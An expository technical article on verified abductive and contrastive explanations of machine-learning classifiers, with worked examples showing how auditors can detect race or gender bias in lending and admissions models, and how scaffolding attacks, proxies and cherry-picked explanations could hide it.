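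*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes the terms "prime implicant" and "abductive explanation", which researchers often use interchangeably. A prime implicant is a fact about the whole classifier, and an abductive explanation is a prime implicant that is also true of the person concerned. In the paper's loan example, the explanation for why an applicant called Alice was refused is that she is female and owns no property. An auditor who suspects discrimination is looking for this kind of explanation.

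### Finding an explanation by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues compute an abductive explanation by starting with all the applicant's values fixed and trying to free them one at a time. Each time they free a feature, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the remaining fixed values but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the feature returns to its original value and becomes part of the explanation; otherwise it stays free.

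The table shows the procedure for the applicant above, starting with her bank balance.

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Refused applicant found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Age 30, education, credit 750 | None | Balance stays free |
| Credit | Age 30, education | None | Credit stays free |
| Age | Education | Age 19, credit 600, balance 1,000 | Keep age |
| Purpose | Age 30 | Car loan, credit 600, balance 1,000 | Keep purpose |

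The result is {age, purpose}. If the procedure frees age, purpose and credit first, the applicant's balance still guarantees approval at each step. Only the last test, which frees balance, produces a counterexample, so the explanation is {balance}. Testing credit last gives {credit}. The model and the applicant are the same each time, so the different explanations result only from the order of the features. A feature tested early is likely to be dropped, because many others are still fixed and can guarantee the decision without it.

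The procedure needs only one pass through the features. When a counterexample forces it to keep a feature, later steps only free more of the others, so the same counterexample still applies. The resulting explanation is minimal, but another explanation may have fewer features. For example, {age, purpose} has two features, although {credit} is sufficient on its own.

The solver needs the model in logical form. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, describe the encoding for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree's output is 1". The solver receives these statements, the fixed values and the opposite of the model's decision. If no input satisfies all of them, there is no counterexample and the fixed values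 are sufficient.

Ignatiev and colleagues encode each ReLU in a neural network as two linear cases. The unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers why the model made a decision, while a contrastive explanation answers why it did not make a different one. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed and all other features stayed the same. It names only the features, whereas a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values.

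For the approved applicant to be refused, her credit score and balance must both fall, and either her age or her purpose must change. Her contrastive explanations are therefore {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a collection. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, state that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the example, {credit} and {balance} each hit both contrastive explanations. Age hits only the first and purpose only the second, so they have to appear together.

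A sufficient set of fixed features must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free to change, and changing them could reverse the decision.

This duality lets a program list every explanation of a decision. It also means that gender appears in some abductive explanation of a decision exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. To show that gender played no part in the decision, an auditor needs the full list of one kind or the other, and Biradar and colleagues warn that such a list can be too long to understand.

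### Limiting the distance

Requiring a guarantee over the whole domain can make explanations very large. For an image, the solver may replace every unlisted pixel with any brightness at all, so the explanation may need most of the picture. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore consider only inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$\forall x\in\mathcal{D}:\quad \bigl(x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in S\bigr)\ \wedge\ \lVert x-v\rVert_p\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v)$$

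The subscript $p$ stands for the way of measuring distance, such as the sum of all changes or the largest single change.

They illustrate the effect with a classifier that returns 1 when $0<x_1<2$ and $4x_1\ge x_2+x_3$, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), if features can change by any amount, the only explanation contains all three, because a large enough change to any one alters the output. If the changes may total at most 1, $x_1$ is sufficient by itself, because with $x_1$ fixed at 1, $x_2+x_3$ can't exceed 3, which is below the limit of 4.

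An adversarial example is a nearby input that gets a different decision, and many programs search for such inputs or prove that none exist. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that such a program can replace the solver in the deletion algorithm, which queries it at most once per feature. Explanation methods therefore benefit when these programs become faster.

The restriction makes the guarantee weaker, and the size of the explanation depends on the chosen distance. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a handwritten zero that the network always recognised when every pixel could change by at most 1% of the brightness range, so the explanation was empty. When larger changes were allowed, the explanation included more pixels. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a further option of excluding inputs that violate a stated constraint. A lender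 could use such a constraint to exclude inputs in which an applicant's years of employment exceed their age.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, by Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), uses distance limits for a different guarantee. The user names a dangerous error, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. The paper's method, ViTaX, selects pixels that strongly affect this confusion and proves that changing them by up to $\varepsilon$ can't make the 60 km/h class score higher than the stop sign class. These pixels may change, whereas the ones listed in an abductive explanation stay fixed. The basic guarantee compares only those two classes, so the same changes might still cause the model to classify the stop sign as a "no passing" sign.

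### Accepting a small chance of error

Allowing some exceptions can also shorten explanations. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) study sets of features that make the decision likely instead of certain. A set is $\delta$-relevant if, when its features are fixed, the model returns the same class with probability above $\delta$.

In the loan example, the full explanation was "female, income €24,000, debts €9,000". Suppose the lender would also refuse 97% of the women in the domain with her income but different debts. The shorter explanation "female, income €24,000" would then meet a 95% threshold. This shortening has a drawback for an auditor, because it can also remove gender if gender changes the decision in fewer than 5% of the relevant cases.

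These explanations are shorter but can be harder to compute. For classifiers written as logical circuits, deciding whether a small enough $\delta$-relevant set exists is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that combines searching with counting. The argument that one pass of deletion is enough also fails, because freeing another feature can raise the probability as well as lower it. Izza and colleagues found practical methods for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and several other simple families. In their experiments, when no single feature could be removed from a set, usually no group of features could be removed either.

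### Why the computation is hard

Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 20 ReLUs has about a million combinations, and one with 100 has about $10^{30}$. A solver can rule out most combinations without examining them individually, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and the deletion algorithm may need one check per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues place the harder problem of finding the smallest explanation at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP.

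The checks are also difficult to run in parallel, because a program can't simply test the features separately and combine the results. In the lending example, the solver can free any one of the four features without finding a counterexample, but freeing all four at once would allow a refusal.

The difficulty depends heavily on the type of model. Biradar and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for naive Bayes classifiers and for monotonic classifiers, whose output can only rise or only fall as a feature increases. Izza and colleagues report that by 2024 solvers could also explain complex tree ensembles. A loan application in the German Credit data has only 20 features, so the deletion algorithm needs at most 20 checks. It is therefore realistic to ask a lender that uses trees for exact explanations. Neural networks that classify images are much harder to explain, and most recent work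 concerns them.

### From VeriX to FAME

VeriX, Wu and colleagues' system, applies the deletion algorithm to images. It first tests the pixels that seem to affect the output least, which makes them more likely to be dropped from the explanation. Each pixel it keeps because of a counterexample comes with an altered image that the network classifies differently.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the average explanation had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, it had 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. When the MNIST pixels were checked in random order, the average explanation grew to 294 pixels. The distance limits were 5% of the brightness range for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB. For digits, the explanations often included black background pixels, because white pixels there could turn one digit into another.

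Wu and colleagues also tested explanations from Anchors by replacing the rest of the image with parts of other images. The prediction stayed the same through all 1,000 replacements for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. They list VeriX's explanations as 100% robust, but only for changes within the small distance limits. The experiment shows that an anchor doesn't guarantee the prediction, but it doesn't compare the two methods under the same changes.

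*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, ICLR 2026) frees many pixels at once. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class overtake the predicted one. If the predicted class leads by at least 5 points and three pixels could contribute at most 1, 2 and 3 points, the program can safely free the first two together, but not all three. After freeing a batch, it recalculates the limits and tries to free more.

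Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX. For a convolutional network on MNIST, VeriX+ produced explanations of 160 pixels in 57 seconds on average, and FAME produced ones of 122 pixels in under 6 seconds. An exact solver then reduced FAME's explanations to 114 pixels, which brought the total time to 34 seconds. FAME was also faster on the other three networks, but on one of them its explanations were larger (333 pixels against 313). Boumazouza and colleagues also explained decisions of a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that their limits become less precise as networks get deeper.

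### When the verifier gives no answer

FAME's bounds are sound but not complete, so it may leave some pixels in the explanation that are safe to free. Wu and colleagues measured this effect in VeriX by replacing its complete verifier with an incomplete one. MNIST explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while computation time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, with the smaller distance limit, explanations grew only from 357 to 385 pixels and the time hardly changed.

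An incomplete verifier can give an auditor false alarms about gender, but not false reassurance. The guarantee still holds when the explanation omits gender, but including gender is no longer evidence that the model uses it. It may be there only because the verifier couldn't determine whether it affects the prediction.

Complete verifiers have the same problem in practice, because users have to stop them after a time limit. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested a standard method on a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, allowing 60 seconds per query. On CIFAR-10, the method took about seven hours per image and left 731 of the 1,024 pixels in the explanation, although the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of those 731.

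They propose a verifier-optimal explanation, which sorts the features into three groups. Invariants are features that the verifier proved safe to vary, counterfactuals are those for which it found a counterexample, and unknowns are those it could not settle. The procedure also lets the unknowns vary in later queries, which gives the verifier more ways to reverse the decision and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same images, the new method took one hour and 49 minutes and kept an average of 733 pixels, of which 467 were counterfactuals and 266 were unknowns.

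A counterfactual pixel in this scheme is weaker evidence than a pixel in a true minimal explanation, because the counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels. In De Palma and colleagues' small example, one feature is an invariant under the standard method but a counterfactual under the new one.

FaVeX, the algorithm that computes these explanations, also reuses work from earlier queries and searches for new counterexamples near the previous best attempt. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10, with standard explanations for the smallest network and verifier-optimal explanations for the others.

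| ReLUs in the network | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| 24,600 | 8/255 | 462 | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 | 16/255 | 733 | 109 minutes |

The distance limits differ between rows, so network size isn't the only reason for the increase. The results for the largest network come from three images, and the two larger networks were trained in a way that makes verification easier. An ordinary network of the same size might take longer or leave more pixels unsettled. Progress has still been rapid, since Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 approach could handle only a few tens of ReLUs. A person can learn little from an explanation that keeps 72% of an image's pixels, even though it is valid.

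### What the theorem covers

A verified abductive explanation proves that $f$ gives the same decision to every input in $\mathcal{D}$ that matches $v$ on the features in $S$. If gender is absent from a refused woman's explanation, an auditor can conclude that the model would also refuse a man whose other data were identical to hers, provided that $\mathcal{D}$ includes him. The proof covers him because he matches her on every feature in the explanation. A SHAP score of zero for gender would not justify the same conclusion.

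If the explanation for a woman's refusal includes gender and is truly minimal, the model approves some man who matches her on the other listed features, but he may differ from her on the unlisted ones. Suppose the model refuses all women with her income and debts, and approves men with the same income and debts only if they have held their job for more than five years. She has held hers for four, so the model would have refused her as a man too, even though gender is in one of her explanations.

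Neither result shows whether the model is fair. An explanation that omits gender covers only one applicant, and the model may still count gender against another. The explanation also doesn't rule out proxies for gender, because a correct proof can rely on a feature such as part-time work.

Proving that a set of features is sufficient for a decision also doesn't show that those features caused it. The approved applicant's credit score alone would have secured the loan, as would her balance alone or her age and purpose together, and nothing in the proof singles one out. Biradar and colleagues point out that if she sees only {age, purpose}, she can't tell whether her credit score played any role, so they combine all the explanations of a decision into a score for each feature.

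The proof doesn't cover the model's confidence. The refused woman scored 0.38. Her explanation guarantees that matching applicants also score below the lender's threshold of 0.5, but some may score 0.49. Chagas and colleagues found that the confidence guaranteed by ordinary abductive explanations of boosted trees was often far below the model's confidence in the original case. Adding a minimum confidence to the definition of an explanation corrected this and made the explanations only slightly longer.

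The theorem also depends on the function $f$ and domain $\mathcal{D}$ that the lender submits. It applies to the deployed system only if that system computes the same function, including rounding. A lender who sets the limits of the domain can influence which features appear in the explanations. A proof also contains no information about intent. A lender could train a hundred models, keep the one whose explanations include gender least often, and supply a correct proof for every explanation.

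## Whether the known attacks work on verified explanations

A scaffolding attack hides race from LIME because most of LIME's altered copies look artificial, so the innocuous classifier decides them. A solver that computes an abductive explanation must account for such inputs, but also for the person's own record with only the race changed, which usually looks real. If that change reverses the decision, every abductive explanation must include race.

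### A feature that every explanation must contain

Take an input $v$ and a second input $v'$ that differs from it only in feature $j$, both in the domain $\mathcal{D}$. The lemma is

$$f(v')\neq f(v)\ \Rightarrow\ j\in S\ \text{ for every abductive explanation } S \text{ of the decision on } v$$

To prove it, suppose some abductive explanation $S$ omits $j$. Then $v'$ matches $v$ on every feature in $S$, because the two inputs differ only in $j$. Since $S$ is sufficient and $v'$ is in the domain, $f(v')=f(v)$, which contradicts the assumption.

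Suppose the lender would have approved the refused woman if she had been a man with otherwise identical data. Gender is then in every abductive explanation of her refusal, so the lender can't leave it out by changing the order in which it tests the features or by choosing which explanation to send her.

The proof doesn't use minimality, so the lemma also holds for the oversized explanations that an incomplete verifier produces. It doesn't hold for probabilistic explanations, which allow exceptions.

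Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) also proved the converse in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. If no change to $j$ alone can alter the decision, the other features together are sufficient, so some minimal sufficient set excludes $j$. A feature is therefore in every explanation exactly when changing it alone can alter the decision. A program can check this with one solver call, without listing any explanations. Checking whether a feature is in at least one explanation can be much harder. For monotonic classifiers, Huang and colleagues showed that this is NP-hard, while checking whether a feature is in every explanation takes polynomial time.

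An auditor who can query the model doesn't need the solver to test a feature with two values, such as gender in these datasets. They can resubmit the application with the gender changed and compare the decisions. *ReasonX* (2026) runs this kind of test on 1,000 cases and treats a changed decision as prima facie evidence of discrimination. Changing sex had the largest effect, followed by age, and changing race alone never altered a prediction. The lemma is more useful to an applicant who can't query the model, because it limits what a lender can omit from a valid explanation.

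### When the changed input is outside the domain

Because $v'$ must lie in the domain, gender can't vary if the lender states a domain that contains only women, so no minimal explanation will include it. The all-female reference group had the same effect on SHAP.

A distance limit can exclude men less visibly. Suppose the data record gender as 0 or 1, and the explanation covers only inputs where no feature changes by more than 0.05. Every input in that domain has the applicant's gender, so gender again drops out of the explanation, however heavily the model penalises women. Limits of this size make sense for pixel brightness but not for a loan application. An auditor could limit the Hamming distance instead. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that an adversarial example at Hamming distance $n$ corresponds to a set of $n$ features whose values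 can change the decision. A limit of one changed feature is therefore enough to include an otherwise identical male applicant in the domain.

Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three ways to define which inputs count: all combinations of values, those that satisfy stated constraints, or those that follow a distribution estimated from data. The lemma applies to the first two. Methods that sample from a distribution can offer only probabilistic guarantees, so they might miss the one relevant applicant.

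### Several protected features at once

Sometimes no single protected feature decides the outcome, but several together do. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision biased if changing one or more protected features, and nothing else, can reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its abductive explanations contains at least one protected feature.

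Their example is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also pass an entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are the protected features. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His admission has two explanations, {grades, male} and {grades, rich hometown}. Neither protected feature appears in both explanations, and changing either one alone would leave him admitted. Changing both would get him rejected, so the decision is biased, and both explanations show this because each includes a protected feature.

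An unbiased decision can also reveal a biased classifier. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, and the college would have admitted her whatever her sex and hometown. One explanation for her admission is {grades, exam}, but the other is {grades, rich hometown}. By a second theorem of Darwiche and Hirth, the classifier must therefore treat two other applicants differently because of their hometowns. Those applicants could be implausible if the domain includes off-distribution inputs, so this is weaker evidence about how the classifier treats real people.

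### A scaffolded classifier with three features

Three features with values 0 and 1 are enough to show what a solver finds in a scaffolded model. Let $r$ be race, $u$ an innocuous feature, and $k$ a feature that equals 1 in all real data. The classifier is

$$f(r,u,k)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } k=1\\ u & \text{if } k=0\end{cases}$$

Every real decision therefore depends on race alone. An explainer whose artificial inputs mostly have $k=0$ will attribute the decisions to $u$.

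Now consider a real person with $r=u=k=1$, for whom the output is 1. A solver that examines all eight combinations of values finds two abductive explanations:

- {$r$, $k$}, because with $k=1$ the output equals $r$, which is 1.
- {$r$, $u$}, because the output is either $r$ or $u$, and both are 1.

No single feature is sufficient, and neither is the set {$u$, $k$}, because the record with $r=0$ and $u=k=1$ is in the domain and gets the opposite decision, 0. That record is also why race is in both explanations, as the lemma requires.

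The scaffolding still adds something irrelevant to the explanations. Neither $k$ nor $u$ affects any real person, but the solver must account for inputs with $k=0$. If the auditor knows that $k$ is always 1 and adds this constraint to the solver, the only explanation left is {$r$}. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) found that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant or superfluous explanations. But the constraint has to be true, and a lender could invent a false one that excludes the record with the race changed.

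The same reasoning applies to the attacks on gradients. If a network is trained with Dimanov and colleagues' penalty, its output can still jump when gender changes. If the jump reverses the decision, every abductive explanation includes gender. In the two-feature example based on the work of Anders and colleagues, the disguised model scores applicants by $0.9\,x_1+90\,(x_2-k)$, where $x_1$ is gender and every real applicant has $x_2=k$. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more. An applicant with $x_1=1$ scores 0.9, and the same applicant with $x_1=0$ scores 0, so every explanation still includes gender. The disguise only adds $x_2$ to the explanations, because a small drop in $x_2$ would now cause a refusal.

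### Turning the full list into scores

Biradar and colleagues tested abductive explanations on scaffolded classifiers experimentally. They first combined all the explanations of a decision into one score per feature, so that they could compare the results with LIME and SHAP. They proposed three scores. If $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the collection of explanations that contain feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in explanation $S$, the scores are

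$$\text{Holler–Packel}=|\mathcal{M}_i|,\qquad \text{Deegan–Packel}=\sum_{S\in\mathcal{M}_i}\frac{1}{|S|},\qquad \text{Responsibility}=\max_{S\in\mathcal{M}_i}\frac{1}{|S|}$$

The first counts the explanations that contain the feature. The second also counts them, but gives short explanations more weight. The third uses only the shortest explanation that contains the feature. A feature in no explanation scores zero on all three, a property that SHAP does not guarantee. For the person with $r=u=k=1$, the scores are:

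| Feature | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ (race) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $k$ (marks real data) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $u$ (innocuous) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A feature that appears in every explanation always gets the highest score on all three measures, although other features may tie with it. Here, all three features tie on Responsibility.

### The experiment on COMPAS and German Credit

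Biradar and colleagues built their scaffolded classifiers much as in the original attack, with the same protected and innocuous features. The detector used 100 boosted trees for COMPAS and 50 for German Credit, each at most three levels deep.

They used the MARCO algorithm to list every explanation. At each step, a logic solver produces a set of features, which the algorithm uses to find one new abductive or contrastive explanation. The algorithm then adds a condition that stops the solver from finding the same explanation again, and repeats until none are left.

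The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the protected feature ranked first, counting ties. The COMPAS rows are for two random features. The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel figures were identical, so they share a column. The last two columns give averages over ten repetitions with different random seeds.

| Dataset and attack | Attacked explainer | Responsibility | Holler–Packel, Deegan–Packel | Responsibility, ten runs | Holler–Packel, Deegan–Packel, ten runs |
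|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME attack | 0 | 92.1 | 84.5 | 91 | 83 |
| COMPAS, SHAP attack | 41.6 | 94.6 | 86.7 | 93 | 84 |
| German Credit, LIME attack | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 53 |
| German Credit, SHAP attack | 0 | 93 | 87 | 25 | 18 |

On COMPAS, the new scores exposed the use of race in most cases, and the results hardly varied between runs. SHAP's figure varied more and averaged 24% over the ten runs.

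In most of the cases where race did not rank first, the explanation was probably still correct. According to Biradar and colleagues, the detector had mistaken a real defendant for an artificial input in these cases, so the innocuous classifier made the decision and race did not determine it. The detector's accuracy on the test defendants supports this. It was 84.3% in the LIME attack and 85.5% in the SHAP attack, each within about a percentage point of the share of cases in which race ranked first on the Holler–Packel score.

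### Why the innocuous features also rank high

Each of the two random features also ranked first on the Responsibility score for about 60% of COMPAS defendants, usually in a tie with race. An auditor who saw only this score could conclude that random numbers mattered as much as race.

The three-feature classifier accounts for these figures quite well. Let $q$ be the share of real people whom the detector recognises as real. The innocuous classifier uses random numbers, so it should agree with the biased one about half the time. When they agree, fixing race and the random features guarantees the decision whichever classifier makes it, as fixing {$r$, $u$} did above, so these features appear together in a short explanation and tie for first on Responsibility. When they disagree, only the features of the classifier that made the decision rank first. Responsibility should therefore rank race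 first in $q+(1-q)/2$ of cases and the random features first in $q/2+(1-q)$. With $q=0.845$, these are 92% and 58%, close to the observed 92.1% and 60.1%.

The tie between race and the random features correctly describes the model over the whole domain, because the model uses the random features on artificial inputs. But it is misleading about real defendants, whose outcomes mostly depend on race. The Holler–Packel score separates race from the random features better, since race is in every explanation and the random features are in only some. Under the LIME attack, it put each random feature first in about 16% of cases, close to the share that the innocuous classifier decided.

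If an auditor asks only whether race appears in the explanations, the attack fails even though the ranking is unclear. An auditor who looks only at the top-ranked feature, or who breaks ties arbitrarily, could still miss the discrimination.

### The German Credit results are much less stable

Biradar and colleagues report in their main text that gender ranked first for at least 87% of German Credit applicants under both attacks. The ten-run averages in the appendix are far lower. Under the SHAP attack, gender ranked first on the Holler–Packel score in 18% of cases, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. One run at 87% and nine at around 10% would produce roughly that average and spread, so the result in the main text may be an outlier.

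By the lemma, if changing gender alone had reversed a decision, gender would have been in every explanation and would have ranked first. Given these low figures, gender alone was not decisive in at least 75% of the cases under the SHAP attack, provided the lists of explanations were complete. In those cases, a low rank for gender doesn't show that the scores failed.

It is harder to explain why the loan rate, the innocuous feature, did not rank first instead. One of the two classifiers makes each decision, and each classifier uses a single feature. That feature must be in every explanation of the decision, as long as changing it does not also change the detector's output. Either gender or the loan rate should then have ranked first for every applicant, so their shares of first places should add up to at least 100%. On COMPAS, the corresponding Holler–Packel shares do add up to about 100%,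 but for German Credit under the SHAP attack they add up to only 33%. Either changing gender or the loan rate often changed the detector's output, or the lists of explanations were incomplete. Biradar and colleagues don't report enough about the individual runs to tell. Each run used only 100 test applicants. If the runs were otherwise alike, that small sample could not explain differences this large, but the detectors may have differed between runs.

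### How far the result extends

The COMPAS result follows almost mathematically from how the classifier works. The biased classifier uses only the race column, so changing that column reverses the decision whenever the detector still classifies the record as real. The experiment confirms that the solver's calculations work on a classifier with a detector of 100 trees, and it measures how often the detector sends real people's records to the wrong classifier. It does not test a model designed by a company that expected abductive explanations.

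Researchers still use the original attack to test new explainers. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a different kind of explainer, follows the same set-up on the COMPAS, German Credit and Communities and Crime datasets. An explainer that passes this test has resisted a detector trained to recognise another method's inputs.

The models were also small. The COMPAS data had 11 features and the German Credit data 12, and all the experiments together took about 24 hours on a laptop. The number of abductive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so listing them all may be impossible for larger models. Darwiche and Hirth avoid the list by computing a single formula that represents every explanation of a decision. This takes time proportional to the size of the classifier's logical circuit, but someone must first convert the classifier into a suitable circuit. An auditor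 can check whether changing gender alone reverses a decision without the list or the formula.

A non-exhaustive literature search found no published attack aimed at abductive explanations. The closest work is Slack and colleagues' attack on counterfactual explanations, which changes where an approximate search stops. Their training procedure assumes that the builder knows which search algorithm the auditor will use, and they do not establish whether the manipulation would transfer to another one. The builder cannot manipulate a complete solver this way, because it reports that no counterexample exists only after ruling out every input in the domain. The lack of published attacks is still weak evidence of safety, since few researchers seem to have tried.

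The lemma indicates that changing the gender entry alone must never reverse a decision if such an attack is to produce valid explanations without gender over a domain that includes both men and women. The builder would achieve this by treating men and women equally, but might also achieve it by storing the same information in a second column.

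## Verified explanations that are true and still mislead

A decision can have several correct explanations, and some may omit a protected feature that the model uses. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant if at least two of three facts are true: the applicant belongs to a racial minority ($r=1$), lives in a certain district ($p_1=1$), and attended a certain school ($p_2=1$). The last two features are proxies for race because most minority applicants have both and few other applicants have either.

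Huang and colleagues analyse the same majority vote, with a fourth feature that the model ignores. For a person with $r=p_1=p_2=1$, any two of the three values guarantee refusal, so the abductive explanations are {$r$, $p_1$}, {$r$, $p_2$} and {$p_1$, $p_2$}. The last is correct and minimal, but it omits race. The lemma in the previous section doesn't rule it out, because changing $r$ alone still leaves two votes for refusal.

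The decisions can still divide almost perfectly by race. If each proxy independently matches race for 90% of people in each group, the lender refuses 99% of minority applicants and 1% of other applicants. It could truthfully give 81% of minority applicants the explanation {$p_1$, $p_2$}.

### Whether race is in some explanations or in all of them

An auditor can ask about race directly instead of reading whichever explanation the lender provides. Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary for a decision if it is in every abductive explanation, and relevant if it is in at least one. For the refusal above, no feature is necessary, and every feature is relevant except the ignored fourth one.

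An auditor can check whether a feature is necessary by changing only that feature and rerunning the model. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, call the theorem behind this test "bittersweet" because it also shows how strict a condition necessity is. Race influences the lender's decisions, but it isn't necessary for this refusal because the proxies can take its place.

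The table compares the cost of this test with the cost of answering related questions, using results from both papers.

| Question about a feature | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in every explanation of this decision? | Linear time | One run of the model per value |
| Is it in some explanation of this decision? | Polynomial time | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
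| How many explanations contain it? | #P-complete | At least as hard |
| Does it ever change a decision by itself? | Polynomial time | In NP |

Solving a #P-complete problem means counting its solutions, which is generally harder than finding one. For a neural network, the question in the last row appears to be easier than the one in the second row, even though it concerns the whole model rather than a single decision. Two inputs that differ only in race and get different decisions are enough to show that the model uses race.

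### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth apply the same tests to protected features. They call a decision biased if every explanation of it contains a protected feature, and a classifier biased if any explanation of any of its decisions contains one.

If race is the only protected feature, the refusal at (1, 1, 1) is not a biased decision, because the explanation {$p_1$, $p_2$} omits race. But the explanation {$r$, $p_1$} proves that the classifier is biased. Since this explanation is minimal, fixing $p_1$ alone doesn't guarantee refusal, so the lender must approve somebody who lives in the district. That person can't belong to the minority, because {$r$, $p_1$} would then guarantee refusal. If we change only that person's race, the lender refuses them. In this example, the two applicants who differ only in race both live in the district and didn't attend the school.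 With proxies that are 90% accurate, 18% of applicants have exactly one proxy, and race alone decides their outcome.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that this holds for any single feature. A feature that is relevant to one decision is necessary for some input. They also measure a feature's importance by counting the inputs for which it is necessary. In decision trees trained on the Adult data, race was among the least important features by this measure. The count includes every combination of values, however implausible, so it does not measure the share of people whose race mattered.

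The result of an audit can depend on whose decision the auditor examines. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college considers exam results, grades, work experience and whether the applicant has applied before, but it also favours people from rich hometowns. Hometown is the protected feature. The college admits three people who differ as follows:

| Applicant | Applied before? | Rich hometown? | Explanations that mention hometown |
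|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Robin | No | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| April | No | No | 0 of 2 |

Scott's admission is biased, and although Robin's is not, the explanations for it still prove that the classifier is biased. An auditor who saw every explanation for April's decision, but none for the others, would find no evidence of bias.

For the majority vote, Darwiche and Hirth's single formula for all the explanations is

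$$(r\wedge p_1)\vee(r\wedge p_2)\vee(p_1\wedge p_2)$$

The auditor replaces every unprotected feature with "true" and checks whether the result is true regardless of race. In this case it is, so the decision is unbiased. To test the classifier, the auditor sets $r$ to true in the formula, which gives "$p_1$ or $p_2$", and then to false, which gives "$p_1$ and $p_2$". The two results differ, so the classifier is biased. Once the formula is available, checking whether a decision is biased takes time proportional to the formula's size.

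The auditor also has to decide which features count as protected. Darwiche and Hirth include zip codes among their examples. If the auditor adds the district and the school to the list, every explanation of the refusal contains a protected feature and the decision counts as biased. But income and job history also correlate with race, so an auditor who protected every correlated feature would flag almost all lending decisions.

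### Removing race from every explanation of a decision

A lender could defeat the test for relevance in individual cases by using values that never occur in practice. As a hypothetical example, not a published attack, suppose the lender records the district and the school as numerical codes, and no applicant has the code 99. The lender could then change the model, without changing any real decision, so that it approves anyone with a 99 in either field and otherwise decides by majority vote as before.

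Changing the district code to 99 now reverses the refusal at (1, 1, 1), and so does changing the school code. By the lemma, both features must be in every explanation. Together they still guarantee refusal, so {$p_1$, $p_2$} is the only explanation, and race is formally irrelevant to the decision. The same is true for all minority applicants with both proxies, who make up 81% of the group in this example.

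An auditor can still detect the bias by searching the whole classifier, which turns up the two district residents who differ only in race. Excluding the code 99 from the domain also reveals the bias, because it brings back the two explanations that mention race.

### Choosing which explanation to show

The lender doesn't have to change its model if it can choose among the explanations. It can get {$p_1$, $p_2$} from the deletion algorithm just by testing race first. Requiring the shortest explanation wouldn't prevent this, because all three explanations have two features. Biradar and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Audemard and colleagues to select an explanation according to the explainer's preferences. That may be useful when the explainer wants to help the reader, but here the lender would be choosing according to its own preferences.

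*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of selection. A utility function ranks all the explanations that the provider's models and methods can produce, and the provider is cherry-picking if it reports any explanation except the one ranked first.

Hinns and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. One counterfactual changes two features, raising her income to €28,000 and making her a man. Another changes three, giving her an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. A lender whose rule is to change as few features as possible should report the first. But it can inspect both and then announce that its rule is to report the counterfactual closest to the applicant's own data. By a standard distance measure, the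 second is slightly closer (1.025 against 1.044), so the lender can report it and appear consistent. Hinns and colleagues call hiding the first counterfactual in this way "omittance".

They consider auditors with three levels of access:

- With full procedural access, the auditor receives the code, models, explanation methods, random seeds and stated ranking rule.
- With partial procedural access, some of these are missing, such as the seeds or the model.
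- With explanation-only access, the auditor sees nothing except the explanations.

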